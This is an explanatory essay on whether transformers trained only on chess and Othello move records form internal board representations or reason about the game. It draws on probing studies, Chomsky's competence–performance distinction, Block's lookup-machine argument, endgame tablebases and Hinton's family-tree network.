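# Does predicting the next move count as reasoning about the game? Performance and competence in language models

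## What does a model trained on move records learn to do?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and outputs a probability for each symbol that could come next. Most language models learn from ordinary text, but the same kind of network can learn from other written sequences, such as the moves in games of chess and Othello. Researchers have trained such models only on lists of moves, without showing them a board or telling them the rules. These models make legal moves nearly all the time, and some of the chess models win more than half their games against a standard chess program on a weak setting.

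People disagree about what this shows. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two explanations. The network may have memorized "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between moves, or it may rely on an internal representation of the process that produces the moves, which in a board game means the position on the board.

### Games as sequences of tokens

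A chess game in the usual notation begins like this: 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3. White has moved a pawn to the square e4, Black has answered with a pawn to e5, and White has brought a knight (N) to f3. Before a language model can read the record, someone has to cut it into tokens, the units of the model's vocabulary, and there is more than one way to do it. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used single characters, so that "N", "f" and "3" are three separate tokens out of a vocabulary of 32. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, preferred a notation that gives the starting and finishing square of each move. The same opening becomes e2e4 e7e5 g1f3, and the model receives six tokens:

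e2, e4, e7, e5, g1, f3

The model's vocabulary has 77 tokens, 64 of which stand for the squares of the board. This version of the move record doesn't state that the piece on g1 is a knight. A human reader knows this from the starting position, but the network can use only the way the piece that starts on g1 moves in the recorded games.

Othello move records leave out more of what happens on the board. The game is played on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other, starting with two discs of each color on the four central squares. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, Black moves first, and players must place each disc so that one or more opposing discs lie in an unbroken straight line between it and another disc of their own color. They then flip every disc trapped this way. A player passes only when no such move is available.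 When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

The federation's sample game opens with Black on C4 and White on C3. Suppose Black continues with D3. The record now reads:

C4, C3, D3

In those three moves the disc on D4 has gone from white to black, back to white, and to black again, but D4 never appears in the list. It can't, because players never place a disc on any of the four central squares, and the 60-token vocabulary of Li and colleagues has no entries for them. The tokens also don't encode where the squares are on the board. A4 is word 4 and H6 is word 58, and *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that the network starts without even the information that a board exists.

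### The training objective

During training, the network receives the start of a recorded game and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next in the game. Here is an invented example for Black's reply to 1.e4, treating each move as one token and using natural logarithms.

| Black's reply | Probability from the model | Penalty if this reply was played |
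|---|---|---|
| e5 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| c5 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| e6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| c6 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| Nf6 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| everything else together | 0.08 | varies |

If the player in the record chose c5, the penalty is 1.20. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the millions of stored numbers that determine its output, so that c5 would have received slightly more probability and the alternatives slightly less. It does this at every point in every game. For a game with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the total penalty is

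$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The loss in this formula is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the record, and it has no term for winning or legality. Suppose Black answers e5 in 60 games out of 100 and c5 in the other 40. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67, while a model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.98. Both losses would be the same if c5 were the better move.

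A model that predicts weak players well should predict weak moves. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes how chess language models predict poorer continuations after a history with implausible moves and better ones after a history of strong play. For anyone hoping to find the rules inside the network, it matters more that a model trained on high-quality games gets no signal to separate illegal moves from terrible legal ones, since strong players make neither (Balogh and Jelasity, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, 2026). This is one reason researchers also train on random games, which can include any legal move but never an illegal one.

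A model can also predict some moves correctly without representing the board. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) used n-gram models, which estimate the next move from how often it has followed the last few moves in a database. The study trained seven of them, one for each band of player ratings, and scored every move by its surprisal, the same negative logarithm as above. An n-gram model stores only counts of short move sequences and doesn't track the position. Training on next-move prediction and getting some moves right is therefore not enough to show that a system represents the game.

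### Inside the network

Most of the networks in this debate are transformers, the design behind current chatbots. The Othello model of Li and colleagues, known as Othello-GPT, is a small one, with about 25 million parameters by the count in *From States to Dynamics* (2026). To predict a move it makes one pass through the following steps:

1. It replaces each token in the game so far with a list of 512 numbers, which training has set.
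2. It sends these lists through eight layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention lets every position in the sequence take in information from earlier positions, with weights that the network computes on the spot, and a further calculation then transforms each list separately. A mask blocks any view of later moves.
3. It converts the final list at the last position into 60 scores, one per token, and the scores into probabilities.

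Activations are the numbers that the network computes as it processes a sequence of moves. Parameters stay fixed after training, whereas activations differ with every sequence, so if the model keeps anything like a board, the activations are the place to look. However, a transformer need not carry a running position from move to move, because it can use the whole list of moves every time. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, contrast this with recurrent networks, which compress the earlier moves into a single state and update it as each new move arrives.

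The standard tool for finding what information a network holds is a probe, a small classifier trained separately to read a fact from the network's activations. Karvonen's chess probes take the 512 activations at some layer and classify a given square in one of 13 ways, as empty or as holding one of six kinds of piece in either color. If a probe is accurate on games it has not seen, the information is present in the activations in a readable form. This does not show that the network uses the information, and Balogh and Jelasity warn that a probe can suggest a sound internal model where there is none.

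An intervention tests whether the model uses the board information that a probe detects in its activations. The researcher keeps the list of moves the same but changes the activations, for instance so that the probe no longer detects a pawn on c2, and then checks whether the model's next moves are legal on the altered board. If the predictions change as the edit implies, the information helped produce them.

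A conventional chess engine such as Stockfish works differently. Its programmers give it the board and the rules. It searches a tree of its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move that scores best against the opponent's strongest replies. As the engineer Chris Hay puts it in IBM's *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess*, "Chess is a search problem." The models in *Mixture of Masters* take in the game record and output the next move with no search program attached and no estimate of what each move is worth. They make one pass through the network per token, so a move may take several passes. The network might still compare future lines within a pass, and only experiments on its activations can show whether it does.

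### What "next-token predictor" can mean

People use this phrase for at least three things, and arguments about language models often slide from one to another.

"Next-move predictor" can mean a system trained to copy records, as described above, or, rather misleadingly, one that has been trained further by reward. Stephen Downes relays a chess example from Garrin McGoldrick. One program predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. Another chooses the move with the best chance of winning, and has learned partly from games it generated through its own exploration. Both output a next move, but it would be odd to call the second program a next-move predictor.

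Today's chatbots are trained first to copy text and then with reinforcement learning, which scores whole responses and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a variant for mathematics and programming in which a correct answer gets a positive reward and a wrong one gets zero. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calling this the major new stage of training to emerge that year. The 2026 LessWrong post *next token prediction is a misleading term* concludes that by the end of this stage the model is no longer trying to predict any specific token in any meaningful sense. That seems too strong as an account of where the model's abilities come from, since reinforcement learning starts from whatever the copying stage produced. Tsilivis and colleagues (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction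 Facilitates Learning*, prove for a simplified model that combining the two stages learns a certain task efficiently, provided that long worked demonstrations are not vanishingly rare in the data.

Finally, the phrase can mean only that a system emits its output one token at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, insist on keeping this apart from training. During training the network always sees the true preceding tokens from the record; in use it sees its own earlier outputs, mistakes included. They also set out the usual defense of working token by token, which is that the probability of any whole sequence equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

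$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

A sufficiently powerful system could produce any pattern of play one token at a time. Producing output this way doesn't show a lack of planning, since someone playing chess by post also sends one move at a time and may have thought about the next five.

Karvonen's chess networks and Othello-GPT were trained purely to copy recorded moves. They never received a reward for winning, so whatever they can do came from fitting the record. This description of the training does not settle what the trained networks compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training by prediction with evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction without making every human thought a thought about reproducing. The comparison is a good reply to the inference that a network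 has no model of the game because it was trained to predict, but it is not evidence that a particular network has one.

### Why board games became the test case

It is hard to say what a model of ordinary text would have to represent, let alone check whether it does. Toshniwal and colleagues proposed using chess to avoid this problem, and much of the later work starts from their paper. The rules of chess are exact, and a short program can replay any list of moves to recover the true position. Walker and Lyons describe that position with 75 facts: the contents of the 64 squares, plus 11 entries for such things as whose turn it is and which castling rights remain. A player without a board would need to get many of these right to make a legal move from the record alone.

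Toshniwal and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on 200,000 chess games, then tested it with prompts in the same notation. For example, after the moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, they added the token f1, the square of a white bishop, and checked which destination square the model ranked highest. The legal answers are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. An answer of g1 would suggest that the model had the wrong piece type for f1, and g2 would suggest that it had failed to track the pawn on that square.

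On 1,000 test positions, each more than 50 moves into a game, the model's top answer was a legal destination square 97.7 percent of the time when the prompt named the piece that the player moved next. The rate fell to 91.9 percent when the prompt named another movable piece, since the record is less of a guide to where that piece would sensibly go. The model named the exact square that the player chose in 52 percent of cases, compared with about 20 percent for a random legal guess. When the model was trained on 15,000 games instead of 200,000, the 97.7 percent rate fell to 74 percent. In a model trained on 50,000 games, restricting attention to the latest 50 tokens cut the legal rate from 92.9 to 86 percent.

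In a variant of the experiment, the researchers added piece letters to some of the training moves so they could test directly whether the model could locate a piece. Given the letter N, the model should name the square of a knight that can move. After training on the full set, it named a suitable square in every test case for the type of piece about to move, and in 99.6 percent of cases for other types. This is better evidence that the model tracks the pieces than legal moves are, because the task requires no judgment about good play. However, the extra letters also gave the model help that a plain record does not.

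Another advantage of board games is that there are far too many possible games to memorize. Toshniwal and colleagues made sure that none of their complete test openings appeared in the training data. Karvonen compared 100 games played by his chess model with the 16 million it had trained on, and by the tenth turn none of them matched any training game. Recall of complete games therefore cannot explain the legal moves. A large stock of partial patterns still could, since a new game can consist of familiar fragments. A high rate of legal moves is a measure of performance, and more than one kind of underlying competence might produce it.

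## When does good play show competence and not just performance?

The distinction between competence and performance comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance as the use of that language in actual situations. People misspeak, abandon sentences halfway and forget what they were saying, so a recording of ordinary speech is a poor guide to what they know of the language. Performance would reflect competence directly only in an ideal speaker with no memory limits, distractions or errors.

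Chomsky called some sentences grammatical but not very acceptable, such as one whose subject is "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". Most people struggle to understand it because the nested clauses strain their memory, but it follows the rules of English, and a reader with a pencil can work out who recognized whom. Chess similarly has legal moves that players hardly ever make, such as 2.Ke2 after 1.e4 e5, which moves White's king forward for no purpose.

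Chomsky also insisted that a grammar describes what speakers know, not the steps by which they produce a sentence. Likewise, two chess players can know the rules equally well but choose their moves in quite different ways. Chomsky added that people's own accounts of what they know may be wrong, which is a reason not to rely on a chatbot's account of how it chose its move.

### Success without competence, and failure with it

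Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give two examples. A student who cheats on a test performs well without competence, and a student who knows the material but panics performs badly despite being competent. Chess has similar cases. A player who gets moves from a hidden engine can beat a master without understanding the position, and a grandmaster with five seconds left may give away a queen despite knowing how queens get captured.

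When a person performs well, we can usually infer competence. Someone who plays forty good moves can normally also set up the pieces, say whose turn it is and spot an illegal move. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* relays the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that this inference doesn't carry over to machines, because one sophisticated performance by a machine is no sign of a broader ability.

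The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, worries more about the opposite mistake, which is to conclude from poor performance that an ability is missing. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall. But they stare longer at a puppet show when an object in it floats without support, as if surprised. They expect things to fall and may lack the motor control to hold on. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax.

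Firestone advises equalizing the constraints on humans and machines before comparing them, by adjusting the conditions for either one. For a fair comparison with a network trained on move records, a human would have to play from only a list of moves, without seeing a board.

### Does the distinction apply to language models?

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) quotes the linguist Roni Katzir's view that when language models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". A person who misreads a nested sentence can try again, but a model's probabilities for the next token depend only on its design, its parameters and the preceding text, and the model computes them in full every time. On this view, nothing like nerves or a short memory can keep a model from showing its competence, and extra time doesn't help.

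Hu and Levy reply that the question itself can get in the way. To find out whether a model has learned English agreement, a researcher can give it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is", or ask it in English which word is most likely to come next. The second method also requires the model to report on its own predictions. Hu and Levy compared both methods on six models of the time. In one task, the model had to prefer "The archer released the arrow" to "The archer released the interview". Measuring the probabilities directly nearly always gave the better score, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy propose that answers to prompts are performance, and that competence, if language models have any, lies in the probabilities.

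Hu and Levy's proposal matters for chatbots, whose chess varies with how a prompt presents the game. It changes little for a network trained only on moves, since researchers already read its probabilities directly instead of asking it questions in English. But the probabilities are still outputs, and a table of stored frequencies could supply them too. If competence is the internal capacity that explains what a system does, the proposal gives a cleaner measure of performance but does not measure competence.

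Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without mentioning knowledge, so that the definitions fit machines. Performance is how closely behavior matches a standard of success, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers use the distinction almost entirely to doubt language models' successes, and treat the failures as evidence that competence is missing. They also describe two things besides awkward questions that can hide a model's competence.

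One reason a competent model might fail is too little computation. Many language models now write out intermediate steps, and they score higher on hard mathematics when allowed more steps, so Katzir's claim that more time doesn't help is no longer true of language models in general. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental network that can repeat its internal calculation before answering. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions it favored "jars", and after more it favored "glow sticks". Katzir's claim fits Othello-GPT better, because that model makes a single pass for every move and cannot spend longer on a hard position.

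The other is interference inside the network, which can affect small models as well. Researchers trained a transformer on modular addition, in which five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. It learned a general method for adding while it still held memorized answers to the training problems, and those answers worsened its results on new problems until later training removed them.

Anyone can explain away a failure by supposing a hidden obstacle, so this explanation needs a demonstration that performance recovers when the obstacle is removed. Millière and Rathkopf cite an early comparison on nested sentences in which people outperformed language models, but only the people had received instructions and training. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, a recovery that was not seen with Nim.

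Much of the argument among linguists is about whether language models are good theories of human language, and answering that would not settle whether a chess network is competent at chess. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argues that language models are not good theories of human language, because human language is a fundamentally different kind of computational system. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, considers it premature to dismiss the models by appeal to Chomsky's distinction, because carefully controlled experiments on them could still constrain theories of human competence.

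### Block's lookup machine

Suppose a system never failed, so that there was nothing to excuse. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that even this would not prove intelligence. He imagined programmers listing every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which one party's replies are sensible. The machine stores the list and works as follows:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
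2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

This machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". All the intelligence in its answers comes from its programmers. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

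In Block's own chess example, a man named Jones plays two grandmasters at once, as Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, copies the second grandmaster's reply onto the first, and continues this way to the end. He appears to play brilliantly against both, but the grandmasters are really playing each other.

Critics suspect that a network trained on human games is like Jones, whose moves come from somebody else. But Block considers his machine unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, not simply because of where its output came from. In a footnote he says that it would be just as unintelligent if its list had come into being by cosmic accident. He also accepts that a machine equipped to learn and solve problems could have intelligence of its own, much as children's intelligence is theirs and not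 their parents'. The processing need not resemble ours, since he would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently. By this standard, the human origin of the training games counts neither for nor against a move predictor.

Block argues that his machine refutes the definition of intelligence he is attacking even if nobody could build it, because a counterexample to a definition only has to be possible. The practical obstacle is the number of possible conversations. He estimates, rather arbitrarily, that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives $10^{1500}$ possible conversations. Someone could amend the definition to require that the system avoid this combinatorial explosion, but they would then be setting a condition on its internal processing and so conceding Block's point.

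He says less about what intelligent processing would involve. He writes that it needs a certain "richness", perhaps something to do with applying abstract principles, and admits that he wishes he could say more.

### A lookup table that plays perfect chess

Chess players use a real machine of this kind, though only for the end of the game. An endgame tablebase is a file that covers every position with a given small number of pieces, kings included, and records who wins with perfect play. Lichess' *Op1*, an article from the free chess website of that name, explains that programmers build such tables backwards from checkmate. In outline:

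1. List every position with the chosen pieces. Where the player to move is checkmated, mark the position as lost for that player.
2. Mark a position as won if the player to move has at least one move to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if the player has legal moves but all of them lead to positions that are won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new marks appear. The positions that remain are draws.

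Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, and promotion turns a pawn into a different piece, so the builders have to finish the tables for those positions first. The tables also store a distance to victory. This can be the number of moves to checkmate. In the tables that Lichess describes, it is the number of moves to checkmate or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win.

To play from the table, a program looks up the position after each of its legal moves and picks the one with the best result, choosing the shortest distance if it is winning. Its play is perfect because the table already accounts for every reply, though it may not be perfect if the table ignores the rule allowing a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move.

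In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, Black could have drawn at move 66 by moving a bishop to h1. According to Lichess, it took about thirty years to establish convincingly that this was the only drawing move. Looking up the position in the table now confirms this almost at once. The server converts the position into an index number, finds the right block of the file, decompresses part of it and returns the stored value.

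A similar lookup routine could fetch a telephone number. The program that built the table, however, derived each result from the rules and the consequences of every possible move. If pawns could no longer promote to knights, the builders could change that program and run it again to get correct results for the new game, but the lookup routine would still return the old values. Each move the table supplies is justified by a computation that finished before the game began.

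### Why a move predictor can't be a table for whole games

The number of chess positions grows too fast for a complete lookup table. Lichess gives about $4.2 \times 10^{14}$ legal positions with seven pieces and $3.8 \times 10^{16}$ with eight, and a chess game starts with 32. Its new tables cover only 1.3 percent of the eight-piece positions and still take up 63 tebibytes (about 69 trillion bytes). Complete eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon". ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* reports that each extra piece has multiplied the storage by more than 100. Othello-GPT, by comparison, has about 25 million parameters.

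A table for a move predictor would have to be larger still, because its input is a list of moves and many lists lead to the same position. The openings 1.d4 d5 2.Nf3 and 1.Nf3 d5 2.d4 need two entries in a table of move lists but only one in a table of positions. If each player had 30 legal moves at every turn, there would be $30^{80}$, or about $10^{118}$, ways to play 40 moves each. A network could save space by storing positions instead, but it would have to work out the position from the list of moves before it could look anything up.

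So a network that plays legal moves in new games isn't consulting a complete table, but it may still not be reasoning. Block points out that a designer who wanted only human-level conversation could combine a small table with a "bag of tricks" like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, which picked out words such as "father" and answered with a stock question about them. Such tricks take up far less room than a complete table. A chess network could similarly memorize common openings and then rely on habits, such as recapturing on the square where the opponent has just captured. Standard notation marks a capture with an x, as in exd5, so the network could often guess the square of the reply without tracking the rest of the board.

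### What would count as reasoning about the game

In a thin sense, a system reasons about a game if it performs any computation on the state of the game that yields a justified move. The computation must derive the move from the position and the rules, not retrieve a result derived earlier. The tablebase lookup therefore doesn't qualify, but the program that built the table does. A network would also qualify if it worked out from the record where the pieces stood and which moves they could make, even if it did so in a single pass and never compared two moves.

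Many people mean more than this by "reasoning". Some may want the system to compare what would follow from different moves, as Stockfish does for millions of positions. Others may want it to grasp reasons, like a player who sees that a sacrifice works because the king has no escape square, and who would drop the idea if there were one. Most of them would not say that Stockfish does this. Two people can therefore agree on everything that happens inside a network and still disagree about whether it reasons.

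None of these senses requires the system to work as people do. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a network that adds by a method no human uses. They count the network as competent at addition if its method is general. They would not count a giant table of memorized sums as competent, because it could not handle a new sum.

Four tests follow from these cases.

1. The system represents the board. Jones fails this one, since he can relay moves without any idea of where the pieces stand.
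2. It uses that representation to choose its moves. Jones could have an accurate board in front of him and ignore it, just as a network may make no use of information that a probe can read.
3. It stays correct off familiar paths. This is where a table of sums breaks down, and where a bag of tricks should sooner or later go wrong. A failure here still needs checking for the obstacles that Firestone and others describe.
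4. It takes consequences into account when it chooses. A tablebase gives moves that reflect every consequence, but only because its builders computed them in advance, so good moves are not enough to pass.

A system that passes the first three tests reasons about the game in the thin sense. The fourth concerns whether the system weighs alternatives, and passing it would require evidence about what the system computes when it chooses a move. Grasping reasons is harder to test, but a system that changes its move when the reason for that move disappears has at least part of what people mean by grasping reasons. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad would add a fifth requirement, grounding, which means that something other than a person's interpretation connects the system's symbols to what they stand for.

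## Does predicting moves well require a model of the game?

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and cognitive psychologist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has argued for years that a system cannot predict well without understanding what it is predicting. His argument goes back to a 1980s experiment with a network of fewer than 600 connections. If he is right, a network that predicts moves accurately must have something like a board inside it, and Jones, who only relays moves, is a poor comparison.

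### The family-tree network

The simplest way to represent things in a neural network is to give each one its own unit. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps to represent many things. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Mounk, Hinton describes the meaning of "cat" as a large set of active features, such as being animate, hairy and about the size of a breadbox. Dogs share many of these features, so when a network adjusts its connections to store a fact about cats, its output about dogs changes too.

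Earlier demonstrations had worked because the experimenter chose suitable patterns by hand. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, wanted the network to find them itself. He drew two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each and exactly the same shape. A fact had three parts, such as Colin, has-aunt and Jennifer. With 12 relationships, the trees gave 104 valid combinations of a person and a relationship. The network completed a fact like this:

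1. The input layer has 24 units for people and 12 for relationships. For Colin's aunts, one unit comes on in each group.
2. The 24 person units feed a group of only six units, and the relationship units feed another six.
3. These 12 units feed a central layer of 12, which feeds a layer of six.
4. The last six feed 24 output units, one for each person. Colin has two aunts, so two output units should come on.

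The input contains no information about which people are similar. Colin's unit is as different from his sister's as from any Italian grandfather's.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts with backpropagation, which adjusts each connection according to how it contributed to the error. After 1,500 passes through the facts, the network got all 100 right. Hinton then looked at the connections into the six units for people. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle one, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. None of these features appeared in the training facts. None of the six units encoded a person's sex, probably because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman). One of the six relationship units had specialized in the sex of the answer.

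Hinton's explanation is that features like generation make the regularities easy to express. A later unit can then carry out what he calls a micro-inference, a rule that helps with many facts at once. For example, if the first person is old and the relationship holds between people of the same age, the second person is old. The narrow layer doesn't explain these features by itself, because six on-off units have 64 possible patterns, enough to give each of the 24 people an arbitrary code.

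That also helps with facts the network has never seen. Hinton trained it twice from different random starting points and tested it each time on the four missing facts. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the better-known account of the same network, mentions only the four correct answers. Eight test answers are not many, but a method that relied on direct correlations would have done very badly, because the person in each question had appeared with wrong answers and never with the right one. The network also slightly activated the matching person in the other family every time, which fits the idea that the two trees shared most of their representation.

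Hinton described each unit by the set of people who activate it, to avoid "awkward questions about whether the network really understands" what "old" means.

### From completing facts to predicting moves

The family-tree network received two symbols and predicted the third, so it was a next-token predictor. In Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a podcast interview, Hinton says he thinks it was the first neural language model to use learned features and backpropagation. He contrasts such models with old-fashioned autocomplete, which used a table of how often each triple of words occurred. Such a table would have had no entry for the four missing family facts.

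Hinton is no longer so cautious about the word "understanding". Suppose someone asks a question, and the next symbol to predict is the first word of the answer. He argues that a system has to understand the question to predict that word, so training it to predict forces it to understand. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), he says, "You have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately."

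Hinton tested GPT-4, a chatbot from OpenAI, with a riddle. The rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants to know what to do so that every room is white in two years. GPT-4 told him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones, and warned that fresh white paint on the yellow rooms might not match. One good answer is weak evidence about how the system found it, but Hinton also has a more general argument. A network has to fit a huge amount of information into a limited number of connections. He told Sana's interviewer that GPT-4 could explain what a compost heap has in common with an atom bomb, which is that in each the reaction speeds itself up. Storing the idea of a chain reaction once takes less capacity than storing every fact about heaps and bombs separately.

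Part of his quarrel with the critics is about the word itself. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh (2024), he complains that they talk "as if statistical correlations aren't understanding". It helps to restate his argument for games, where the thing the network is supposed to understand is much more definite:

1. The next move depends on the position, and the position depends on the whole record.
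2. There are far too many records to store.
3. To predict accurately in new games, a network therefore has to work out from the record whatever facts about the position affect the next move.
4. Training strengthens calculations of this kind because they lower the loss.

For example, White often captures a knight on c6 with a bishop from b5, written b5c6 in notation that names only squares. Black often recaptures with the pawn from d7, but can't if that pawn has already moved to d6. The token b5c6 is the same in both cases, and the pawn may have moved many turns earlier.

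This restatement applies Hinton's reasoning to something he was not discussing. He does say in an interview with StarTalk (2026) that predicting the next word in a document is very much like predicting a Go expert's next move. But he uses the comparison to argue that a system trained this way won't get much better than the experts, and he doesn't discuss whether it would need a representation of the board.

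The argument is also limited, because a network needs to represent only the facts about the position that improve its predictions, and training does little to make it learn facts that rarely matter. How much of the game it has to represent therefore depends on how accurate its predictions must be.

### Perfect prediction and nearly perfect prediction

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) answer this question exactly for any world that is a deterministic finite automaton. Such a machine has a finite number of states, and in each state a token either leads to one definite next state or is invalid. Chess and Othello fit this description, with board positions as the states and moves as the tokens.

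A model makes exact next-token predictions if, after every valid sequence $s$ and for every token $a$,

$$m(a \mid s) > 0 \iff a \text{ is valid after } s,$$

where $m(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model gives to $a$. Vafa and colleagues say that a model recovers the automaton if, after every valid sequence, the continuations it could generate are exactly the valid ones, however long they are. They prove that a model recovers the automaton if and only if its next-token predictions are exact.

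The proof starts from the fact that a model generates a continuation one token at a time, so it can produce a continuation only if it gives each token a positive probability given the tokens before it. If its single-token predictions are always right, it can complete every legal continuation and can never take the first illegal step of an illegal one. Conversely, a model that is right about continuations of every length is right about those of length one.

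So a perfect predictor has the rules of the game only in the sense that it would never break them and could produce any legal game. "Recovery" is about what the model can output, and Block's lookup machine would pass if it were extended to every legal list of moves. To conclude that the network represents the board internally, we also need the argument that it is far too small to hold that list.

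Exactness is also a strange requirement for a model trained on human games, because the model must give every legal move a positive probability, including pointless ones such as 2.Ke2, and every illegal move a probability of zero. Neural networks normally give every move some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count only probabilities above a small threshold. A network could encode that 2.Ke2 is legal and still give it a probability below the threshold because it is rare in human games.

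Vafa and colleagues invented a game called cumulative Connect-4 to show that a model can predict legal moves almost perfectly without tracking the board. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each of which holds $n$ discs. Play continues until the grid is full, even after someone gets four in a row, and the only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 keeps no information about the board, yet it gives probability only to legal moves until a column fills up.

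Its predictions are all legal unless some column is full. Each column can hold anything from 0 to $n$ discs, which is $n+1$ possibilities, and in $n$ of them there is still room. The share of states with room in all seven columns is therefore

$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^7.$$

| Height of the columns | States in which every prediction is legal |
|---|---|
| 6 | 34.0% |
| 100 | 93.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

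With columns 1,000 high, a predictor that ignores the game entirely names a valid move in more than 99 percent of states.

A trained network might well learn something close to this. If the players choose at random among the columns with room, the predictor's loss is $\ln 7$, or about 1.946, at every move. Keeping a perfect count of the discs would lower that loss by only about 0.001, averaged over all the states of the board. Hinton's argument relies on training to force the network to understand, but such a small reduction in loss puts almost no pressure on it to do so.

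A test of single moves can't detect the problem either. Take two boards that differ only in the first column, which has room for two more discs on one board and three on the other. Every column is a legal next move on both, and the shortest sequence of moves that is legal on only one of them drops three discs into the first column. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, guarantees that for any two different states in an automaton with no redundant states, some continuation tells them apart, but that continuation may be long. Vafa and colleagues give a pair of boards that about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ continuations of 29 moves fail to distinguish.

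Chess has a milder version of this. Once White's king has moved, White can't castle, even if the king returns to its square. But while a bishop stands between the king and the rook, White can't castle anyway, so whether the king has moved affects the legal moves only after the bishop leaves. In general, though, a predictor that ignored the board would soon name an illegal move in chess or Othello, which is much less likely in cumulative Connect-4. The counterexample shows that a percentage of legal moves can't establish that a network has a model of the board, but because Othello differs in this way, it doesn't show that Othello-GPT lacks one. Vafa and colleagues did, however, find Othello models that did well on the usual tests even though their implied rules were far from coherent.

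Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, prove that a specially designed transformer with a single layer can reach exact prediction in simpler worlds. These worlds are described in STRIPS, a standard language for planning problems, in which each action requires certain facts to be true and makes other facts true or false. The transformer can correctly judge whether any sequence of actions in such a world is valid. For each fact that an action requires, it uses attention to find the latest earlier action that changed that fact and check whether that action made it true. A chess network could similarly use the latest move to or from g1 to determine whether the square is empty. Othello is harder because a move can flip discs on squares not named in the move.

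Núñez-Molina and colleagues also trained transformers on lists of actions, and a standard planning program could use the resulting models to reach goals that were not in the training data. This is much stronger evidence of a usable world model than a high rate of legal moves. However, the training data included invalid sequences labeled as such, which game records do not contain.

### Belief states and general agents

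The rules of chess involve no chance, but human players are not fully predictable. To predict their moves as well as possible, a network has to account for things that aren't in the game record, such as how strong the players are.

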